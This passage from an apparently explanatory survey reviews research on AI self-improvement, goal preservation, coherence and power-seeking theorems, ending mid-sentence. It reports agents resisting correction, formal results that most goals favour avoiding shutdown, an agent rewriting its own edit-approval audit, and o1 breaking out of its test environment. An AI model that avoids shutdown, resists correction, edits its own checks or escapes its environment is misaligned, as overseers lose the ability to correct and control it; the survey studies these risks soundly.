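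By contrast, errors in what an agent knows can cause a loss that stays limited however long the agent runs. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that chooses perfectly but whose utility function is off by up to 0.1 per step loses at most 2 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 2, because it never makes a change that looks bad according to that slightly inaccurate function.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it, and they don't claim that a typical agent would do this badly. Their result still weakens the preservation step where it would matter most in practice, because an agent early in self-improvement is likely to choose imperfectly, and a guarantee for perfect choosers doesn't apply to it.

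### Edits that make an agent worse at learning

A self-change can leave the goal alone and still do damage. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, study what happens to an agent's ability to learn when it keeps making edits that raise its utility. They sort self-modifications along five axes, which the invoice agent can illustrate:

| Axis | What the agent changes | Example |
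|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How it trains and when it stops | It trains for longer on each month's bills |
| Representational | Which patterns it can express | It begins to use combinations of supplier and date |
| Architectural | How its parts connect | It routes each bill through a memory lookup first |
| Substrate | The machine it runs on | It moves to a cheaper computer with less memory |
| Metacognitive | How it picks and approves edits | It stops testing edits that look minor |

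For example, the agent might learn to spot fraud from 20 past bills and be allowed to add any rule that improves its score on them. It could end up with one rule per bill, such as "flag the bill that arrived from this supplier on 3 March". It would then score perfectly on the 20 bills without having learned anything about a 21st. Each edit would still have looked rational when the agent made it, because it raised the score.

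The theory measures this danger by capacity. One standard measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the available patterns can sort into two groups in every possible way. If the agent can only choose an amount and flag every bill above it, its capacity is 1, because it can never flag the smaller of two bills without also flagging the larger. If it can write a separate rule for each bill, its capacity is unlimited, and it can fit any set of past labels, even meaningless ones.

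Wang and colleagues prove that learning stays reliable if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of the sets of patterns that the agent could reach through its way of editing itself. Learning is reliable if, with high probability, enough examples will bring the agent close to the best pattern available to it, wherever the examples come from. Their revised version makes clear that the limit must cover all the reachable sets taken together. An agent that considered only one pattern at a time would have minimal capacity at every step, but over many steps it might reach any pattern.

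They also show that some agents will cross the line by following their own utility. The proof assumes that the agent gets utility for fitting its current data, plus a bonus for capacity itself, and that it can always find an edit that adds capacity without hurting the fit. The result depends heavily on the bonus, because without it the agent might stop adding capacity on its own, though nothing guarantees that it would.

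On the substrate axis, an agent can damage its ability to learn by moving itself to a more limited machine. If that machine has a fixed number of memory states, the agent may no longer be able to learn even a single cut-off among the whole numbers. This resembles Schmidhuber's machine deleting its own proof searcher, except that here the agent may still need what it has lost.

As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose that an edit must pass two gates. The agent has to do better by a set margin on examples held back from training, and the new patterns must stay within a capacity limit fixed in advance to suit the amount of data. Suppose the invoice agent gets 30% of the held-back bills wrong, this measurement could be off by 3 percentage points either way, and the company wants a real gain of at least 2 points per edit. Because the old and new scores could both be off, the new measured error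 must be no higher than 30 − (2 × 3 + 2) = 22%. If the true error starts at 30% and the best the agent could do within the capacity limit is 10%, it can make at most (30 − 10)/2 = 10 such edits. After that it needs more data and a higher limit, so the gains from this sort of self-improvement can't keep compounding unless the supply of data also grows.

The gates work only if the agent can't weaken them. The rule that approves edits must either stay fixed or change only in ways that keep the same limit. An agent that can make any change on the metacognitive axis could rewrite the rule, like an invoice agent that edits its own audit.

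The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees when examples are drawn independently from one fixed source, so it does not imply that self-improving systems will stop learning. Large neural networks often do much better than this kind of theory suggests. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent that kept editing did noticeably worse than an agent with the two gates, but its performance did not collapse. Its final test loss was 0.409, against 0.350 for the gated agent (lower is better).

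*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to attempts to correct an AI. Training on human feedback works only if the system can generalise from a limited number of corrections. If its edits have expanded its capacity too far, it may fit each correction and change nothing else. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent resists correction because it would threaten the agent's goal. An agent that has damaged its ability to learn could be just as hard to correct without that motive.

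## From 2016: whether more capable systems become more like agents

The agents in these mathematical models plan and compare outcomes from the start, so the theorems don't show whether a system that does neither would begin to do so as it improved. Most AI systems of the 2010s labelled photographs, translated sentences or ranked search results, and had almost none of Ngo's six components of agency. If such systems become agents by getting better at their work, self-improvement makes almost any AI system more of an agent. Otherwise, a translation program could become much better at translating without becoming more of an agent.

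### Tools and agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a system a tool. An agent makes the same calculation but carries out the best option itself. Calculating and acting are separate steps in most software, so programmers can leave out the acting. For example, an invoice program could recommend payments without making them.

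Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would displace tools because they would be more profitable and more intelligent.

The argument about profit concerns the people who check the tool's work. If a person accounts for half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast trading program can only double the speed of trading. In "advanced chess", where people team up with chess programs, the people at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Such pressure gives people a reason to hand over control, but it doesn't make the program more likely to plan.

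The argument about intelligence is more directly relevant to self-improvement. Branwen claims that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose bills above a certain amount need a manager's signature, and a program has to find the cut-off, somewhere between $0 and $1,000, to within a dollar. If it learns from whatever bills come in, it will need about a thousand of them before two fall close enough to the cut-off on either side. If it can choose which amounts to ask about, it can start at $500, then try $250 or $750, and keep halving the range. Ten questions are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

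Branwen finds similar gains at every level of a neural network, though they don't all add agency:

| Where the system makes choices | Example | Gain in agency |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one calculation | It gives more weight to the relevant words in a sentence | None to speak of |
| During training | It practises more on examples it gets wrong | Very little |
| In gathering data | It asks for the label it would learn most from | Some, because it compares what different questions would achieve |
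| In designing networks | It tries out different architectures | Depends on whether it plans the search or follows a recipe |
| In the outside world | It tries a grip with a robot arm and adjusts | More, because its choices depend on their consequences |

The case is strongest in the last row. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a recording of its movements contains few if any successes to learn from. An arm that can try its best guess and build on the result will learn to grip. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

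Branwen also gives a proof that an agent can always match a tool, because the agent can choose not to act when acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and Branwen concedes that training it may take much more computing power. The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it doesn't show that a particular tool will become an agent by improving.

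*Tools want to become agents* offers a mechanism for that. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. This requires the tool to count itself among the resources and the person to accept the plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts more weight on training. It holds that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and cites o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. That is good evidence that a system trained on hard problems may work around obstacles nobody asked it to tackle, but weaker evidence about systems with narrower training.

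### Improvement without a self

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) accepted that AI could improve recursively, and that this could produce agents, but saw no need for an agent to run the process. He described AI research as a set of loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips. Specialised programs could take over one task after another until people did little more than describe what they wanted and judge the results.

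For example, the company with the invoices could use one program to propose fraud rules, another to test them on old bills, and a third to make the winning version run faster. An engineer would decide what to install. If the company used some of the gains to improve the first program, the next round would start with a better one. The system would then improve recursively, even though no program in it represents the whole system or plans for it.

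Drexler also separates learning from competence. People change as they learn a job, but developers can train a system, freeze it and release copies that no longer learn. They can then collect the copies' mistakes and train a new version centrally. Drexler thinks this usually works better than letting each copy modify itself, because the new version benefits from the experience of all the copies.

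He also expects optimisation to make a system focus more narrowly on its task. A component that uses computing time on other matters is slower than one that doesn't, so selecting for speed and accuracy will tend to remove the extra planning. This seems right for bounded tasks like compressing a network, but wrong for a task like "earn as much money as you can", where long-range planning is part of doing well.

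Drexler argued that developers would have little practical reason to build general, self-modifying agents if a collection of AI services, each doing bounded tasks, could do everything such agents could. He also pointed out that the ability to improve AI would come before the wider abilities an AI would need to seize control, so developers could use it in ordinary research first. But he admitted that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, that services might interact in agent-like ways, and that somebody would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it.

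His argument about incentives has not held up in the market. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. This doesn't refute his argument about what is possible, since a company may choose to improve its AI with agents even if it could have done so without them.

### An AI that only predicts

Drexler's services can include agents with limited tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would not be an agent. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. People could use it for scientific research, for designing safer AI, and for checking the actions of agents. For example, it could estimate the chance that a payment by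 the invoice agent is fraudulent, and the company's software could block any payment above a set risk.

But predicting can become a way of acting. Suppose a program predicts that a supplier will go bankrupt. Banks see the prediction and call in their loans, which bankrupts the supplier. If training rewards predictions that come true after release, it will favour predictions that cause the events they predict, even if nobody intended this. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call such unplanned goal-directed behaviour "implicit agency". They trace it to two common ways of training AI. One is imitating human text, which may pass on human drives, and the other is rewarding answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

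Their design changes both. Before training, software marks each statement as either a direct observation or something somebody claimed. A sentence such as "I must not be shut down" then becomes evidence about whoever wrote it rather than a pattern for the system to copy. The system is trained on a fixed set of data, and what happens after someone uses a prediction never affects the training. Bengio and colleagues call such training consequence-invariant.

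They prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Intuitively, serious harm would take many coordinated errors, because a safety check withholds any answer that the predictor itself rates as too risky. As a rough illustration, suppose a harmful scheme needed the predictor to underestimate the danger on 20 particular questions. If each error had a 1 in 10 chance and the errors were independent, all 20 would occur with probability 1 in 10²⁰. Errors within one network aren't independent, so for the proof they instead assume that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training starts from and that training doesn't favour them.

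If this works, extra computing power would make the system more accurate without making it more of an agent, a clear exception to the claim that improvement brings agency. So far it is only a design. Bengio and colleagues list what the software that labels statements must do but give no algorithm for it. Their guarantee also covers only the predictor. Anyone could place the predictor in a loop that queries it for the action that would best achieve some goal and then takes that action.

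### A basin or a flat plain

Both proposals assume that a system will stay the way its designers made it. Krueger's 2019 post, *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, calls the opposite view the convergent rationality thesis. It holds that as an AI's capabilities increase without limit, so does its tendency to act as a rational agent. A strong version implies that a system built to follow fixed rules, or to look only one step ahead, would start choosing its actions by their long-term consequences. It would start to treat itself as an agent, so the designers' plan not to build one would fail even if the system never outwitted anyone.

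Krueger doubts the strong version partly because of his labelling program. He compares the levels of rationality that self-improvement may never reach to ω, the first infinite ordinal number, which can't be reached by starting from a finite number and repeatedly adding 1. He adds that random changes and evolution-like competition might carry a system past such a level even if its own improvements wouldn't.

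Krueger sees the strongest support for the thesis in inner optimisers. If a task is complex enough, the simplest solution that training can find may be a network that contains a planning process. A system can also get around limits on its design. In the comments on the post, a reader quotes OpenAI's account of a simulated robot whose controller had no internal memory. OpenAI believed that the robot sometimes stored information in the position of its arms. Against the thesis, Krueger observes that rationality looks largely like a design choice to a machine-learning researcher. A developer can build a system that ignores the future or uses a fixed, flawed model of the world.

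The commenters supply examples of flaws that would disappear if an agent built its own successor:

- **A decision rule.** An agent follows causal decision theory, which means it judges an action only by what the action causes. It expects to deal with others who can read its successor's code and predict what the successor will do. A successor that reliably keeps bargains would get better offers, so the agent builds one that follows a different rule.
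- **A false belief.** An agent is certain that 51 is prime and can never change its mind. It sees no need to build this belief into its successor, because it expects any competent reasoner to find the same thing. The successor works out that 51 = 3 × 17.
- **An odd preference.** A paperclip maximiser also hates the idea of anyone printing one particular string of 64 characters. Nobody would print it except as a threat. The agent therefore leaves the preference out of its successor, so that threats of this kind have no effect.

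These are good examples of self-correction, but each begins with an almost perfectly rational agent and adds one flaw. The commenter who gives them admits that messier agents might not behave this way. Even in the decision-rule example, the correction may be incomplete. Krueger reports the view that an agent of this type can't fully adopt the better rule, because it would have had to follow that rule all along. Under its original rule, it has no reason to make its successor honour predictions that others made before the change.

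Another commenter, Donald Hobson, describes a flaw that would survive in a new form. An agent that cares only about the next hour builds a helper that cares only about the first hour after its own creation. The helper is a far more powerful agent but no more sensible. It may go on acting for aeons, still obsessed with that hour and worried that its clock is wrong.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes the disagreement in terms of a landscape, where each point is a way an AI could decide what to do. If the thesis is true, the landscape has a basin with consequentialism at the bottom, and systems that change at all tend to slide into it. Byrnes at first pictured a flat plain with scattered dangerous patches, which a drifting system might wander into but would not be pulled towards. After reading the examples of self-correction, he listed six exceptions to his claim that there was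 no systematic pull. So the landscape probably slopes in some places, most clearly near agents that are already close to rational.

Byrnes and the AI researcher Rohin Shah both thought that the debate left out the main reason to expect agents, which is that people will build them on purpose. Krueger agreed that this was the larger source of risk. The thesis matters most if people try not to build agents. Such restraint could work if the thesis is false, but if it is true, developers could all act in good faith and still end up with agents. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, added that a very capable system that had not become an agent could still help somebody build one.

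### The money pump

Omohundro's argument that AIs will want to be rational is the best-known attempt to give a general reason why more capable systems would become more like agents. He argues that an agent with inconsistent preferences will waste things it values, so an agent that can change itself will repair those preferences.

The standard illustration is a money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. Suppose the agent has a quince and $10, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it likes better:

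| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | $10.00 |
| 1 | Quince and 1 cent | Pear | $9.99 |
| 2 | Pear and 1 cent | Apple | $9.98 |
| 3 | Apple and 1 cent | Quince | $9.97 |

The agent approved of every trade, but it now has the fruit it started with and three cents less. After 333 rounds it has spent $9.99 and still has the same fruit. It prefers more fruit to less, and it could have bought more with that money.

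Coherence theorems generalise this by showing that an agent that avoids every such predictable loss must act as if it were maximising expected utility. A consistent fruit trader might assign a utility of 3 to apples, 2 to pears and 1 to quinces. The trader would then pay to swap a quince for an apple, but never to swap back.

Shah objected that this rules out no behaviour. A utility function can give the circular trader's entire history, with all its swaps, a score of 1 and every other history 0. The trader maximises this function perfectly. Similarly, a robot that lies on the ground and twitches maximises a function that rewards just those twitches. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, we can't use the fact that an AI maximises one to determine whether it pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

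This is a sound objection to deriving agency from the theorems alone. The trader seems to lose only because we have assumed that it cares about fruit and money, and not about the pattern of its own trades. Shah still thought that capable AI would probably become goal-directed, because people want to achieve things with AI and know of few other ways to build a system that does so.

Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts page, accepts the logic and asks what would happen to an agent with more ordinary preferences. For the risk of loss to change such an agent without outside help, she thinks roughly four things have to be true:

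1. It can detect the inconsistency, which may be hidden among thousands of preferences that it has never listed.
2. The likely loss is large enough to be worth attention.
3. The loss motivates it to become consistent. It might instead conclude that losing money this way is fine, since it approved of every trade.
4. It is able to change its own preferences.

The second condition will often fail. If the trader meets the full cycle ten times a year, it loses 30 cents a year, so a repair that costs $5 in computing time would take almost 17 years to pay for itself. If the trader meets the cycle every minute, the same repair would pay for itself in under three hours.

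If the conditions do hold, Grace expects the agent to become a less conflicted version of itself. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on something like twelve. It is very unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades, or to do nothing but twitch. It will also push harder towards whatever it wants, because it will no longer work against itself like two people who keep taking the wheel from each other to drive to different towns.

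Grace concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, and probably towards more goal-directed behavior, but that it may often be too weak to matter. Self-improvement should strengthen this pressure, because an agent that can edit its own goals meets the fourth condition by definition, and one that understands itself better is more likely to meet the first. But the pressure applies only to systems that already have preferences their choices could frustrate, which a tool like Google Maps does not.

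### Consistent preferences in larger models

Researchers have since tried to measure whether language models become more coherent as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied preferences by writing 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asking 23 models to choose between two of them. They presented each pair in both orders, since a model might favour whichever option came first.

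From the answers, they estimated an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome. The variance allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average of 1 and y an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. The better this model predicts choices it hasn't seen, the more the preferences resemble a single ranking.

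The fit improved as the models got larger, and cycles like the one in the money pump became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of such sets, because two of the eight ways to settle three pairs are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

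Mazeika and colleagues also tested something closer to planning. They described 20 simple situations in which one of two starting points was more likely to lead to a good result. In larger models, the value placed on each starting point more closely matched the value of its likely results, as it would if the models treated the starting points as means to an end. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

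This is substantial evidence that models' stated preferences are coherent. It is weaker evidence that models act on those preferences over a long task, because nearly all the answers were a single letter. The cause of the coherence is also uncertain. Larger models had similar preferences to one another, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on overlapping text. If so, the models became more coherent through training, not by detecting and fixing losses of their own.

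One result even points to a lasting inconsistency. The researchers offered the models $1,000 at once or a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, discounted the delayed money hyperbolically, as people often do, and this pattern fitted better in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the models give considerable weight to the long term. But hyperbolic discounting makes preferences change as time passes. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.2t for a wait of t months. It prefers $100 now to $110 next month, since 110/1.2 is about 92. If both payments are delayed by a year, it prefers the $110, since 110/3.6 is about 30.6 and 100/3.4 is about 29.4. A trader could charge it for switching from the $100 to the $110 and, a year later, charge it again for switching back.

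### Inconsistent errors on harder tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured coherence by giving models the same task many times and checking whether the errors all went the same way. They split the total error into squared bias, which is the square of the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance, which is how much the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

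Suppose the right amount on a bill is $100 and the agent reads the bill twice:

| Answers | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110, $110 | $110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| $100, $120 | $110 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| $90, $110 | $100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

A high error-incoherence score means that a model's errors are inconsistent, and the score can rise while the model improves. If squared bias falls from 100 to 10 and variance from 100 to 40, total error drops from 200 to 50. Error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though the answers vary less.

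Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance.

Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. The researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same science question or programming task. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although about equally successful. Difficulty can't explain that difference, but the difference doesn't prove that length causes incoherence, because incoherence may instead make attempts longer.

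Size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 models, which go up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, models were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models did better overall, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

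Hägele and colleagues predict from this that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this only partly, because their tasks had clear right answers and, in their view, training had not rewarded the wrong thing. They say that if it did, bias could come to dominate as models improved. For example, an agent accidentally rewarded for paying bills twice might do so more reliably as it became more capable.

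The two studies' broader conclusions are in tension, but their measurements are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues asked which outcomes a model prefers, while Hägele and colleagues asked how consistently it fails at a task. A model may have stable preferences and still fail in a different way on each attempt. Both studies found that larger models were more consistent on short, easy questions. The problems with consistency appeared in long, hard tasks, which the preference questions didn't test.

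This matters for the claim about self-improvement because one part of agency can grow faster than another. Larger models seem to have more orderly preferences, but their ability to carry out a long plan without straying from it has not grown as reliably. Both studies compared models that developers had trained, so neither shows how a system would change itself.

Hägele and colleagues did find a way to reduce incoherence that an agent could add to its own scaffold. When they averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. If the squared bias is 10 and the variance 40, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 10 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. An invoice agent that learned to read each bill four times and average the results would become more coherent in this sense. It couldn't do the same with payments,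 because payments it has already sent can't be averaged.

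## From 2016: whether most goals favour power and self-improvement

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences would still need a reason to improve itself. Omohundro and Bostrom thought that almost any goal provides one, but they argued mainly from examples. Since 2016, other researchers have tried to prove this claim for goals in general. Most have studied power, roughly the ability to achieve many different goals. Self-improvement is one way to gain it.

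### Taking resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built the first formal model of Omohundro's argument. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent spends resources to change some of the regions, which may yield more resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it may not care about some regions at all.

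Suppose one region is a forest. Without resources from the forest, the agent can reach a utility of 50 in the rest of the universe. With them, it can reach 80, and collecting them yields at least as many resources as it uses, as building solar panels does. If the agent doesn't care about the forest, every optimal plan takes resources from it. The same holds if the state of the forest can affect the agent's utility by at most 20, because 80 is more than 50 + 20. If the forest can affect its utility by 20 and the resources would raise the 50 only to 65, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent takes them.

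This supports Omohundro's claim about resources better than his claim about self-improvement. The agent in the model always finds the best plan, so it gains nothing by learning to plan better. It is also outside the universe it acts on, which makes "intelligence enhancement" awkward to represent, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge. They suggest representing it with an agent that can act only every hundred turns until it acquires a certain resource, and more often after that. This would represent a faster computer but not better judgement.

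### One room or three

The best-known theorems are about options. Suppose a robot stands between two doors. The left door leads to room A, where the robot must stay for good. The right door leads to a hallway, from which it can choose room B, C or D and stay there. We know nothing about the robot's goal, so we give each room a random value from the same range. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to have the highest value, so if only the final room matters, the robot should go right for three quarters of goals.

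Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a position s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. R(s) is the reward for being at s now, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over possible goals, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. If each room's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, room A has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

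Nobody knows the true odds of an AI having one goal or another, so Turner and colleagues also define "most goals" without using those odds. They take any goal and shuffle its values among the outcomes. If the robot values the rooms at 10, 4, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign these values, and 18 of them put the 10 on B, C or D. The general theorem applies when one move leads to a set of options that includes a relabelled copy of the other move's options, and no third move leads to either set. Under these conditions, for every goal, at least as many shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

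Shutdown is like room A because a switched-off agent has no choices left, so most goals in these models favour avoiding it. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the guaranteed share from half to three quarters in one of the original examples. It adds that perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

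The tendency depends on looking ahead. A robot whose goal concerns only its next position compares room A with the hallway, and a random goal is equally likely to favour either.

### When self-improvement adds options

Self-improvement is like going through the right door if the improved agent can do everything it could before, and more. A planning module the invoice agent can switch off would qualify, unless installing it made the agent miss its noon deadline.

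The comparison also assumes that the robot has the same goal in the hallway as when it chose the door. Suppose going through the right door scrambles its goal. The robot will then choose between B, C and D without regard to its present goal. The right door is worth only the average of the three rooms to the robot now, and half of random goals favour room A. So extra options give an agent a reason to improve itself only if it expects its later self to want much the same things.

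The robot's choice makes outcomes possible or impossible, but most real choices only change how likely outcomes are. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney therefore measures power by the range of probabilities that an agent can bring about. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, an agent with a random goal will probably choose the first option. If that option lets the agent do at least slightly better whatever its goal, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept a small risk to get it.

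Tarsney treats cognitive self-improvement as a way to get more information, including from evidence the agent already has. Free information can't make the agent's prospects worse, because the agent can always ignore it. I. J. Good, who predicted an intelligence explosion, also proved a theorem to this effect.

Suppose the invoice agent has a bill that is 70% likely to be genuine. Paying a genuine bill is worth 10 to the agent, paying a fake one costs it 20, and holding the bill is worth 0. Paying now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the agent first perfected its fraud check, it would pay the bill only if it was genuine, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The improvement is worth 7 − 1 = 6, so the agent should make it if it costs less than that.

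Real upgrades usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options for agents with unknown goals. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose one of two upgrades. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes should choose the first upgrade, which guarantees success, over the second, which would succeed 5/6 of the time. An agent that wants just one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Without knowing which kind of goal an agent has, we can't predict which upgrade it will want.

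Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Agents with almost any goal would be tempted by it, so an AI with a good chance of gaining such power through self-improvement would have a strong motive to improve itself. Whether an AI would have that motive is much harder to predict if it shares the world with many strong competitors.

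### Random goals

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts in *Instrumental Convergence?* that random goals favour self-improvement. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds that it would tend to keep those desires, at least in many simple decisions, and to prefer choices that lead to more choices later. He doesn't find a general tendency towards cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

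A preference for more choices doesn't make an agent cautious. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and that it faces the same choice again each time it survives. Most of the plans open to it begin by playing. So, other things being equal, an agent that has random desires and fixes its whole plan in advance will probably play.

Gallow also finds a preference for choices that leave less to chance. An equal chance of each of four outcomes is worth the average of four random values, so it will usually be neither very good nor very bad. A single guaranteed outcome is more likely to have an unusually high value, so when there are many options, the best one is more likely to be guaranteed. Gallow suggests that this preference may count against cognitive enhancement, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose once it thinks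 better.

This seems to treat the agent's later choices as too random. If the improved agent keeps its goal, it will use its better judgement to pursue that goal, so the original agent can expect good results without knowing how its successor will get them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point about a strong chess program, whose weaker opponent can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

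One of Gallow's proofs shows that, for any two complete plans, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. A commenter on Gallow's draft replied that little follows from this about how the best plan begins. In the robot example, "go left to A" and "go right, then to B" are equally likely to be the better plan, but there is a three-in-four chance that the best of all four plans begins with going right.

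The commenter then imagines an agent that can either change numbers describing the world by 0.01 per step, or spend one step on technology and then change them by 0.1 per step. In 100 steps, it could move a number by at most 1 without the technology and by 9.9 with it. Nearly all goals that call for large changes would therefore favour starting with the technology. Gallow wasn't sure. He agreed that more plans might start with the technology, but thought they would also be less predictable.

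### Goals that come from training

One of the main objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) is that an AI's goals come from training, not from a random draw. The philosopher David Thorstad grants that if someone shuffled the values in an agent's goal, most of the resulting versions would favour avoiding shutdown. But he doubts that the agent could easily have had those other goals. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her didn't get that preference by luck, and adding blackmail and murder to their options wouldn't make them any more likely to prefer a crime.

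He also questions counting options. Suppose the designers replace the robot's room A with "Dreamland", a set of nine connected rooms that the robot can never leave and where it can do nothing but count sheep. Nine of the twelve rooms are now on the left, so three quarters of random goals favour going left. If the theorem predicts real behaviour, designers could make an AI harmless by offering it a Dreamland. But a clever AI might see that the nine rooms are much the same, in which case we can't predict much about what it will do from the number of options.

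Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but he separates this from the stronger claims that agents will pursue power and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. More money would help most people with most of their goals, but they don't rob banks to get it, because they also care about other people and the law. He concludes that the leading arguments, formal and informal, don't establish the claim about permanent loss of control, which the case for catastrophe depends on.

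He is less worried than many AI safety researchers that training will produce badly wrong goals. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, its answer was no. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with real power.

Thorstad's objections weaken predictions of catastrophe more than they weaken the motive for self-improvement, because an AI may have good reason to plan better without having any reason to overpower anyone. Training could even strengthen the motive, since companies want AI for long, difficult jobs, and better planning helps more with those than with many random goals. But training could also make an AI averse to seeking power or changing itself. Tarsney notes that such an aversion would prevent us from being certain of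 any instrumental goal.

### A successor as a rival

The robot with the scrambled goal had no general reason to prefer the larger set of rooms. If its later self would be stronger and work against its present goal, the robot would have a reason to avoid the change.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) uses a model in which the strong can take whatever they want from the weak. A paperclip-making AI that starts out weak could build a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The second AI would want resources for its own purposes and be strong enough to take them from the first, which would then make no paperclips. The first AI therefore leaves the second switched off. It would still build an AI to research better ways of making paperclips, because it could withhold resources from a researcher that had no power. In this model, an AI has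 a motive to become more skilled but not more powerful.

Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by activating separate, specialised AIs. He considers whether the paperclip AI could give a power-seeking AI the goal of handing over the power it gains. But the power-seeking AI might never be certain that it had enough power to complete its task, so it might keep accumulating more, just as Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. Gans concedes that the argument fails if a single AI can improve itself and commit its later self to the original goal.

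In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib, a law professor, argues that editing oneself is risky too. People fear advanced AI because they don't know how to make a more capable system share their goals, and an AI that creates a more capable successor has the same problem. An AI might seem to have an advantage because it can copy its own goal, but Salib finds three difficulties:

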